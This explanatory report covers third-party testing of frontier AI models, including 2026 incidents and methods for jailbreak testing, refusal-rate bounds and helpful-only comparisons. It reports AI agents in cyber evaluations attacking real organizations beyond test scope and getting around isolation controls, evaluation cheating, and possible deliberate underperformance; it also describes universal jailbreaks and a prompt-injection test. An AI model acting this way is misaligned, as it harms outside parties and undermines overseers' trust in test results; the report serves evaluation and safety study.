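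OpenAI reported a different type of failure in tests by Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in its test environment gave them access anyway. The fictional target in one challenge happened to share its name with a real domain. According to OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the model mistook the real website for part of the exercise and exploited it. Poor isolation caused this failure, and the model was otherwise doing roughly what Irregular had asked.

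In four incidents, all during cyber evaluations that one partner had built, Anthropic found that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that models had breached three real organizations, in evaluations going back to April. The earliest breach seems to have gone unnoticed, or at least undisclosed, for about three months.

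To look for other cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to recognize misconduct by others.

The lack of safeguards probably made these incidents more likely, since a classifier may stop an agent from attacking a website whether or not the website is real. But testing without classifiers can be safe if the agent can reach only simulated targets. Keeping the tests inside the company would not have removed the danger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that broke into Hugging Face that same month did so during internal tests, after getting around controls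 meant to isolate them from the internet.

There had already been warning signs. In April 2026, AISI published an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

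### What changed after the incidents

AISI stopped the affected test within about an hour of discovering what the agents were doing. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, along with checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

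The monitoring should help a great deal, because in July AISI learned of the problem from a general security alert about unusual data transfers, after the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for up to three days. AISI also began searching its records for similar cases. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, iTnews reported. It planned an independent review by METR, although the two were still deciding what the review would cover.

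On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and remaining work. Another post, on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Its title, "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", suggests that AISI did not attribute the incident to test design alone. This matters for access because better isolation protects outsiders from an agent during a test but does not change what the agent is inclined to do elsewhere.

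Outlook Business reports that by 18 August OpenAI had strengthened isolation and network controls in its own research systems, while some training and evaluation work remained on hold. According to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*, the company is also revising its terms for high-risk outside tests, including how evaluators set the scope of a test, isolate it, handle credentials and monitor the agents, and when they must stop or call for help. The new terms could make testing safer without reducing what evaluators learn, as long as getting approval doesn't use up the few days they often have.

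Anthropic took the blunter step of halting external cyber evaluations, which it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026. While the halt lasts, it prevents further accidents in those tests but leaves Anthropic as the main judge of its models' cyber abilities.

Tests with reduced safeguards continued after the incidents. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also included runs without cyber classifiers, but only in simulation. In a simulation, an agent that can't download its usual tools may score lower than a real attacker would, and an agent that recognizes the simulation may behave differently. AISI had allowed internet access in July to avoid the first problem.

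### Safer access and its limits

One option is an API that returns log-probabilities or selected activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues suggest that the developer limit each API account to the functions a particular test needs and check the queries for suspicious patterns. But log-probabilities can make distillation easier, and fine-tuning interfaces are in the riskiest access category in their matrix, so they recommend fine-tuning in a closed environment. The evaluator also has to trust that the returned values come from the model the developer intends to release.

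Testing at the developer's offices keeps the weights and passwords in the building. METR and Redwood Research worked this way after the Hugging Face break-in. On-site testing suits a short investigation better than weeks of repeated tests, and evaluators may not want to bring questions they have to keep secret. The Frontier Model Forum considers outsiders especially helpful in classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. Testers in those areas are also the least likely to be free to load their questions onto a company's computers.

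A secure enclave could solve part of this problem. It is a protected area of a computer's hardware, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents. An evaluator could run tests on the weights without being able to copy them, and in principle the same technique could hide the test questions from the developer. However, an attacker can sometimes infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. Enclaves also protect only the information inside them, so one would not have stopped the agents in AISI's test, which had permission to use the internet.

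Hurel and colleagues also recommend security checks on evaluators' staff, with access depending on each person's clearance. These checks reduce the risk of a deliberate leak, but well-vetted people can still set up a network incorrectly. The checks also favour government institutes and established companies over universities and small nonprofits, which may not be able to afford them. Since qualified evaluators are already scarce, strict vetting could leave developers with very few to choose from.

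Audit logs record what each evaluator does, so the developer can spot theft or a hijacked account. The developer can also read the evaluator's questions in the logs, so some evaluators want the developer to keep no record of their queries. In one compromise, the evaluator holds the full logs and the developer sees only the volume and timing of queries, unless there is an incident. Logs are of limited use for preventing harm if nobody reads them until after it has happened.

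Passwords that expire automatically take less effort and have fewer drawbacks. They directly address access persistence, which Hurel and colleagues rate high for three of their eight types of access. A short expiry time can interrupt a long test, but the developer can renew the password.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and have developers and evaluators share responsibility for most procedures and contract terms. This division fits the protection of weights and accounts, which are on the developer's systems, but it fits the July incidents less well because the faulty environments belonged to the evaluators. Hurel and colleagues do propose that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. For tests that are supposed to be offline, the assessment could require an automatic check for an internet connection before every run, which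 would probably have caught the faults behind the Irregular and Anthropic incidents.

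## What tests of deployed safeguards reveal

Testing a model with its safeguards on avoids much of the risk that makes developers reluctant to share other versions. The evaluator uses the system customers get, or a close copy, and tries to make it do things the developer has prohibited.

### How a safeguard test works

The evaluator chooses a set of prohibited requests or sometimes gets them from the developer, as AISI did from OpenAI when it tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. The developer's list shows whether the safeguards enforce the developer's policy, while an evaluator's list can also reveal dangerous requests that the policy allows. A good test also includes harmless requests from the same field, because otherwise a system that refused every question about viruses would get a perfect score.

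SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on requests it thought the model should refuse and on harmless ones. According to OpenAI, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, so greater caution about biology in general may explain a small part of the improvement.

The evaluator then sends the prohibited requests in plain words and counts the refusals. Some systems fail this test, but passing it is weak evidence of safety. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without its production classifiers, OpenAI found that the model responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology requests. The model refused only 10.3% of severe biology prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier models. The two sets contained different requests, but the large gap suggests that refusals of plain requests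 are a poor predictor of how a model responds to attacks.

Next, skilled testers spend a fixed amount of time looking for jailbreaks. They mainly want a universal jailbreak, because someone planning a cyberattack would need answers to dozens of questions and one lucky answer would be of little use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, adds that the information a jailbreak produces has to be accurate as well as harmful.

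Testers also have to grade the answers, since a model can stop refusing and still give vague or wrong ones. Experts can do the grading, or testers can give the jailbroken model tasks with checkable results. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-5.6, using the best universal jailbreak from automated searches that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, so the safeguards blocked about seven in eight of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

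Finally, the testers report what they found, the developer tries to fix it, and the testers test again. OpenAI's fixes reduced the success rate of that attack from 10.0% to 0%. Repeating an old attack shows only that the developer has blocked that attack, so testers also need time to look for new ones.

### What the measures leave out

Four quantities appear often in reports of these tests.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
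|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of prohibited requests that the system declines or blocks | Resistance to other attacks, and the danger of the answers it does give |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Working time that skilled testers need to find an attack that works across many requests | Earlier experience, computing costs, and the time a novice would need |
| Coverage | Share of the test requests on which the jailbreak works | Requests outside the test set, and differences in danger within it |
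| Answer quality | How accurate and complete the answers are | Whether the user could carry out the instructions |

Refusals are harder to count when a system can avoid answering in other ways. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public counterpart to Mythos 5, passes sensitive cyber and biology requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A useful-looking answer may therefore come from Opus, and a tester who doesn't notice the switch will misjudge both the safeguards and the quality of Fable's own answers.

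Expert hours are easy to compare but can mislead. They measure the time needed to find an attack, while someone who copies a published attack may need only minutes. They also leave out what testers learned from earlier models, which can be considerable, since OpenAI uses some of the same private red-teamers for successive launches. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching, the number of attempts and the cost of computing matter more than expert hours.

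### AISI's results up to the end of 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of testing. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. The prohibited information obtained through these attacks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

The report's main evidence of improvement compares two leading systems, labelled Model A and Model B, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. AISI tested both for biological misuse. A tester needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for Model A, which then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. Finding a jailbreak for Model B took more than seven hours, and it worked on 89% of the requests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

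The safeguards of Model B were clearly harder to break, but the 40-fold difference in time compares two different tasks. The tester broke Model A with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for Model B. The seven hours spent on Model B therefore include the work of finding an attack, which the 10 minutes spent on Model A do not. If someone published the attack on Model B, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed the vulnerability. However, AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop such an attack. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields.

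Progress elsewhere was uneven. On one model, AISI needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold in the time needed to jailbreak them for the same type of request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

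More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success (*R*² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a company's next model will resist attacks better because it is more capable, or that results for one company's models apply to another's.

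### Results on 2026 models

The best-documented results on 2026 models come mainly from developers' accounts of other people's tests.

| Model | Testers | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six expert hours | A universal cyber jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic | Thousands of hours in total | No universal jailbreak found before launch |
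| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organizations | More than a month | Findings that OpenAI says it fixed before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organizations | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI says the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external tests. That is encouraging, but it doesn't replace a retest by AISI, which had just broken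 the earlier safeguards.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found new universal jailbreaks in each. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them, with no apparent loss of skill on public benchmarks. OpenAI says that before launch it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results are strong evidence that a skilled and well-informed team could break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, and AISI's expectation suggests that the fixes would not prevent this for long.

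Fable 5 seems to have done much better. Anthropic reports that its safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it, although many users complained that they blocked too much. Soon after the launch in June 2026, someone claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic later published a list of the cyber harms that Fable's classifiers should and should not block, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Settling such disputes requires definitions like these, because a prompt that gets an answer the classifiers weren't meant to block may reveal a gap in the policy but doesn't show that the classifiers failed.

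When the companies write about CAISI's tests, they describe weaknesses found and repaired more than they report scores. OpenAI says it tested its safeguards against biological misuse jointly with CAISI and AISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the government teams found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences, and that the company used them to improve its filters. These accounts are useful evidence that the tests led to repairs, but they can't be used to compare models.

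### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and that the time and knowledge the testers had were enough to find it. A failed search proves much less. Let *A* be all the attacks that anyone could make on a system, *T* the attacks that the testers tried, and *h*(*a*) the amount of harmful help that attack *a* obtains. Since *T* is only part of *A*,

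max *h*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *h*(*a*) over *A*.

A test of a safeguarded model measures what the testers could get from it, which is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could get. If the testers get nothing, the bound is zero. That is true of every system, so it doesn't rule out any level of success by a better attacker.

A long failed search can still be good evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours without finding one. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that rate is below about one per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence, since 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001. But at one per 1,000 hours, attackers who spent 50,000 hours after release would still find about 50. The calculation also assumes that attackers work like the testers, and some may have better ideas. Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 make an easy universal jailbreak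 unlikely, but they don't rule one out.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the four private organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the policies while preserving the model's skill. OpenAI's internal searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it added mitigations for them. It doesn't say whether those jailbreaks would have met the criteria it set for the outside testers, so the two results may not conflict. Still, someone who saw only the external result could easily have concluded that there were no jailbreaks left to find.

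### Time, knowledge and account bans

More time allows more attempts, and the chance of resisting all of them falls quickly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a system would withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and a good defence may stop a whole family of attacks. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks, which is a stricter measure than a refusal rate averaged over single attempts.

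Testers' knowledge of the safeguards also affects the results. AISI knew more about GPT-5.6's defences than an ordinary attacker would, so a similarly skilled outsider would probably need longer than the few hours AISI took. For Astra, OpenAI says that the private testers were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, while many of its own testers could also read the main model's chain of thought and the internal policies. This extra knowledge may partly explain why the internal team found more.

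Account bans have the opposite effect. An evaluator exempt from bans can fail hundreds of times and carry on, while an attacker would have to be more careful or keep opening new accounts. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal policy for Astra to accounts it considers high-risk. An evaluator with a clean account and an attacker with a suspicious history may therefore face different safeguards, even if they use the same model on the same day.

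Exemptions make sense when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible in a short time. To learn how well the full system stops an ordinary attacker, the evaluator should also test with some accounts that have no exemptions. Each report should state which kind of account the testers used, how long they had and what they could see. Otherwise, the same result of "six hours" for two models may reflect very different levels of protection.

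### The case for testing the released system

The strongest reason to test a model with its safeguards on is that people use it that way. Tests of a helpful-only model can show what would happen if every safeguard failed, but not how likely that is. The model and its safeguards can also fail in combination. For example, a capable model may handle an obscure language that a weaker monitoring model can't. A test of the whole system could find this problem even if tests of each model alone missed it.

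Developers also use these tests to repair their safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Fixing them is worthwhile even if others remain, because each fix can increase the time and skill an attacker needs. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay widespread misuse and give governments and companies time to prepare, so safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail.

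Testing deployed safeguards doesn't require the developer to make or share a version without them, so there is less to steal or misuse. AISI's agents had no cyber classifiers when they attacked real targets in July 2026, and a test of deployed safeguards would have kept those classifiers on. A successful jailbreak can still turn a safeguarded model into a capable attacker, so tests with agents need isolation, and testers have to be careful about what they publish. The New York Times withheld the name of a system from which AISI's team had obtained instructions for making a lethal mixture.

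Outsiders can repeat the tests after release without special access to the model, although they may need the developer's consent to avoid a ban. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) sent realistic requests for help with chemical weapons to four released models for *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, without access to models that lacked safeguards. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with less than 15%. Those models are now old, but the work shows that outsiders can find large differences between companies' safeguards without relying on the companies' own figures.

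Developers can also pay outsiders to find flaws in safeguards. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a bounty programme through which selected researchers can submit universal jailbreaks. After release, testers can check whether old fixes still work and whether new attacks have appeared, as long as the model stays available. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 for all users on 12 June, three days after launch, because of US export controls, and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, 2026).

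## Comparing a model with and without its safeguards

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a safeguarded model 200 tasks in hazardous chemistry. The model refuses 170 of them, attempts the other 30 and solves 18. Its score of 18 out of 200, or 9%, fairly reflects what a user would get by asking plainly, but it is a very poor measure of what the model can do, because nobody knows how the model would have done on the 170 tasks it refused. Its capability on this test could be anywhere from 9%, if it could have solved none of those tasks, to 94% (188 out of 200), if it could have solved all of them.

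### How much a refusal rate hides

Let *s* be the share of all tasks that the model solves, *r* the share it refuses, and *q* the share of the refused tasks that it could have solved if it had tried. Its capability *c* is then

*c* = *s* + *r* × *q*.

The evaluator can count *s* and *r* but can't observe *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Without further assumptions, the test therefore establishes only that

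*s* ≤ *c* ≤ *s* + *r*.

The gap between the two bounds equals the refusal rate, so it is 85 percentage points in the example. A bigger test of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. Given 2,000 similar tasks, the model would refuse about 1,700, and the gap would still be about 85 points.

The model solved 18 of the 30 tasks it attempted, or 60%. Applying that figure, *s* ÷ (1 − *r*), to the full set of tasks assumes that the refused tasks were as hard for the model as the ones it attempted. But developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may demand more skill than the rest. Some may demand less, since simplicity can be what makes a recipe dangerous. So 60% could be too high or too low. Even if the assumption holds, the figure rests on only 30 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%.

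The upper bound assumes that the model did its best on the tasks it attempted. If it deliberately failed some of the 12 it got wrong, its capability could be above 94%, and an evaluator who can't rule this out can't set an upper bound below 100%. The same problem arises if poor elicitation caused some of the failures.

The lower bound is more reliable, but it does not hold if the model gets answers without having the skill. In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research, an agent that carries out long research tasks on the web. The *deep research system card* reports that the agent's success rate on college-level capture-the-flag challenges fell from 56.8% to 39% when OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the agent found hints or solutions online.

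OpenAI has reported both bounds for one of its biology tests. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65%, or 83.8% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%, which is between the two scores. The model answered 81.2% of the questions and got about 80% of those right, so its score would be almost exactly at the threshold if the refused questions were of average difficulty. OpenAI compares the higher figure with the threshold, which is the cautious choice. That figure can overstate what the model knows, but it understates it only if the model did less than its best on the questions it answered.

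### Four combinations of ability and refusal

An evaluator with access to both versions of a model can measure much of what the refusals hide. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should therefore report tests of both. They set out what the results would imply for release, depending on whether the version without safeguards has dangerous capabilities and whether the version with safeguards reliably refuses dangerous requests.

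| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer through an API or to publish the weights |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe through an API with restrictions; the developer should keep the weights secure and offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards |
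| Dangerous | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

An outsider who tests only the safeguarded model can see whether it refuses, but can't tell whether it would be dangerous without its safeguards. Publishing the weights may be fine if the underlying model is harmless, but disastrous if it is dangerous. Someone who tests just the helpful-only version may find a dangerous capability without learning whether ordinary users can reach it.

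The distinction is urgent even for models whose weights stay private, because customers may be able to remove safeguards through a fine-tuning service. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with no restrictions on the training data. They considered it trivial to remove the models' refusals by fine-tuning, and they found no published results from Google on what either model could do without those refusals.

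The table simplifies a good deal. Ability and refusal both come in degrees, so a model's row depends on where someone sets the thresholds. "Not dangerous" can only mean that the evaluators failed to elicit a dangerous ability. A model that refuses plain requests may still comply when jailbroken, which is why Bowen and colleagues also want developers to test how easily attackers can get around the safeguards. But placing a model in the table requires very little disclosure, because a developer could keep the exact scores secret and say only whether each version had crossed a stated threshold.

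### The 2025 case study

Bowen and colleagues tested their scheme on four models current in early 2025. Without pre-mitigation versions, they used WMDP-Chem as a substitute for the capability test. WMDP-Chem is a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but they are mild enough that the models almost never refused. Because *r* is close to zero, the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal, at least for these questions.

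For the refusal test, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests like those a person planning an attack might make. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, then judged whether each model had complied. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the three models with low compliance had each complied with 5 of the 39 requests.

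| Model | Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | Compliance with the 39 requests | Interval for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | 6–27% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | 35–65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | 6–27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | 6–27% |

A set of 39 requests is far too small to rank the three models that mostly refused.

Bowen and colleagues then counted a model as dangerous if its accuracy was above 60%. By that standard, GPT-4o was dangerous and often complied, so OpenAI should have strengthened its safeguards before any release. o1 was about as capable but usually refused, which made it a candidate for API release with well-protected weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below the threshold and mostly refused. With an 80% threshold, none of the four counts as dangerous, and GPT-4o's compliance becomes a warning about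 OpenAI's next models. In a July 2025 summary, Bowen and colleagues call both the 60% threshold and a 20% threshold for compliance arbitrary, and describe the case study as a proof of concept. The 20% threshold also falls inside the interval for each of the three models that mostly refused, so it is uncertain whether they are below it.

The weakest step is the suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have been safe even with published weights. Bowen and colleagues describe their capability measure as a lower bound, so a score of 55% can't show that a model's capability is below 60%. Better prompts or search tools might have raised the score, and a model that answers 55% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test may be much better or worse at planning an attack.

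Experiments by Bowen and colleagues on Meta's Llama 3 models partly support the substitute. Because the weights are public, the researchers could make helpful-only versions by fine-tuning five models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 69–99% to 6% or less. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by at most two percentage points. For that kind of question, a safeguarded model's score seems to be a good guide to its score without refusals.

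It is harder to tell from these experiments whether multiple-choice accuracy is a good guide to dangerous ability. Accuracy on the 39 open-ended requests showed no clear trend, and Bowen and colleagues trust it less than multiple-choice accuracy. One reason appears in their figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused 84% of the requests and answered 18% correctly. These add up to 102%, so the grader must have misjudged some answers.

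### Developers' results for both versions

Developers can make the comparison directly. Bowen and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing results for o1 before and after mitigation, and OpenAI did so again for deep research. The pre-mitigation version of deep research was for research use only. According to OpenAI, it was post-trained differently from the released model and did not have the released model's additional safety training.

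The biology results for deep research differ greatly from test to test. One set of long-form questions covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Without safeguards, the model scored above 20% at every stage. The released model refused and scored 0% on the steps needed for physical success. An outsider with only the released model would have had *s* = 0 and *r* close to 1, and could only have placed the model's capability somewhere between 0% and 100%. Dividing successes by attempts would not have worked either, because the model made almost no attempts.

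On 350 multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, the same outsider would have come much closer to the score without safeguards. With web browsing, the version without safeguards scored 62% and the released version scored 55%. This 7-point gap is about the largest that chance alone would be likely to produce if each version had answered a separate sample of 350 questions. Both answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. OpenAI's confidence intervals don't show how much smaller, because by default they cover variation between attempts at the same questions and leave out variation from the choice of questions.

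In the cyber tests without browsing, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation model to improve its performance, but did not do the same for the other models. This makes sense when the aim is to find the highest score any version can reach. However, the difference between the scores with and without safeguards then combines the effect of the safeguards with the effect of these adjustments.

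A comparison can also show how much a safeguard contributes. OpenAI tested deep research against prompt injection. One text attack, which tried to make the model answer with a word such as "hacked", succeeded in 4.04% of 198 trials before the safety training and in none of 197 trials after it. The first result shows that the attack was fairly weak to begin with, since the model resisted about 96% of the attempts without the training. The second result alone would not have shown this. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones in its test.

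### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI went further with gpt-oss in August 2025. Because the weights are public, the main danger is that someone trains away the refusals, and a test of the released version would have missed this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI played the part of an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing to train it further.

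The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to 0%, and with some tuning it kept its performance on GPQA, a general science test. They then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it practice on biology data. Some of the data were laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

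On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it always refused. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. Unlike a simple helpful-only test, this comparison therefore estimates what a determined attacker could train the model to do, including things it couldn't do before that training.

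In the cyber tests, by contrast, the released gpt-oss never refused, so *r* was zero and anti-refusal training had nothing to uncover. Further training on hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulations of larger networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. An outsider testing the released model would have reached nearly the same conclusion as OpenAI did with its fine-tuned version.

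An evaluator can often tell from the refusal rate whether it is worth testing a separate version without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues, who compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests. They used the ordinary version for the cybersecurity tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time, so refusals could have lowered its score by at most 0.7 percentage points.

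The jump from 0% to above the expert baseline did not change OpenAI's overall judgement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that neither the default version nor the fine-tuned one reached the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. By OpenAI's assessment, gpt-oss lacked dangerous capabilities in Bowen and colleagues' sense, and publishing it was defensible. But a score of 0% from the released version would not have been evidence that the model lacked those capabilities.

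### Weak or reluctant helpful-only models

The comparison can mislead if the version without safeguards is flawed, for example because it is less capable than the released model. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the released versions of deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, and the pre-mitigation model did worse. The gap could be chance, since the margin of error on 108 questions is about 8 points either way. If the gap is real, the pre-mitigation model fails Bowen and colleagues' requirement that it at least match the released one on uncontroversial tasks. Their smallest Llama model also answered fewer open-ended chemistry requests correctly after training to comply (5% instead of 15%), a difference of only about four requests.

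A helpful-only model may still refuse some requests. After Bowen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, it still refused 21% of the open-ended chemistry requests and answered 23% correctly. Taken at face value, those figures put its capability on this test between 23% and 44%, with the bounds calculated in the same way as for a safeguarded model.

Some safeguards remain in both versions. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Fine-tuning the model to comply doesn't teach it the missing material. To estimate the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut, so the missing data seems to have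 mattered little. They still think an attacker might improve the model further by training it on the filtered documents.

An evaluator with both versions can guard against a weak helpful-only model by running every test on both and taking the better result as the lower bound on capability. OpenAI reports SecureBio's results for the railfree and ordinary versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in roughly this way, giving the strongest configuration's score on each of four biology benchmarks, including 53.5% on a virology test and 68.3% on a test called World-Class Bio. These are the right figures for judging how dangerous the model could be, but OpenAI doesn't say which version earned each score, so readers can't work out how much refusal training lowered the ordinary version's scores. METR also had two versions of the model, which would allow the same kind of comparison for AI agents.

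### One model released with two levels of safeguards

In 2026, developers began to offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. Anthropic does this with the public Claude Fable 5 and the non-public Mythos 5. OpenAI does it with GPT-5.6, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and with GPT-6 Astra, which has public and restricted levels of cyber access.

These releases are useful for comparison because the two versions can be very similar. If the developer only switches off a classifier, the underlying model stays the same. The two versions of deep research, by contrast, had different training. But the restricted version isn't necessarily a helpful-only model, so a test of it may still understate what the model can do.

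Testing only the public version can be badly misleading, especially with Fable 5, because Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the requests in its place. In another invented example, a tester sends Fable 200 cyber tasks. Fable answers 80 itself and solves 64, while Opus answers the other 120 and solves 36. A tester who doesn't notice the switch sees 100 successes and no refusals, and concludes that Fable's capability is exactly 50%. A tester who notices has to treat the 120 tasks as refusals by Fable. Fable's capability then lies between 64 ÷ 200 = 32%, if it would have failed all 120, and 184 ÷ 200 = 92%, if it would have solved them all. A system that quietly substitutes another model can therefore be harder to evaluate than one that refuses openly, because its refusal rate appears to be zero.

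With GPT-5.6, the tester would at least know that something had blocked the answers. An outsider who had found OpenAI's universal jailbreak but tested only the protected system on CyberGym would have learned that the model could solve at least 10.0% of the tasks. The outsider could not have learned from the blocked tasks that the jailbroken model would solve 83.0% without blocking.

Safeguards can hide a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. If AISI had left GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers on, they might have blocked some of the model's out-of-scope simulated attacks early on. AISI would then have learned that the classifiers worked, but perhaps not how often the model would have completed such an attack without them.

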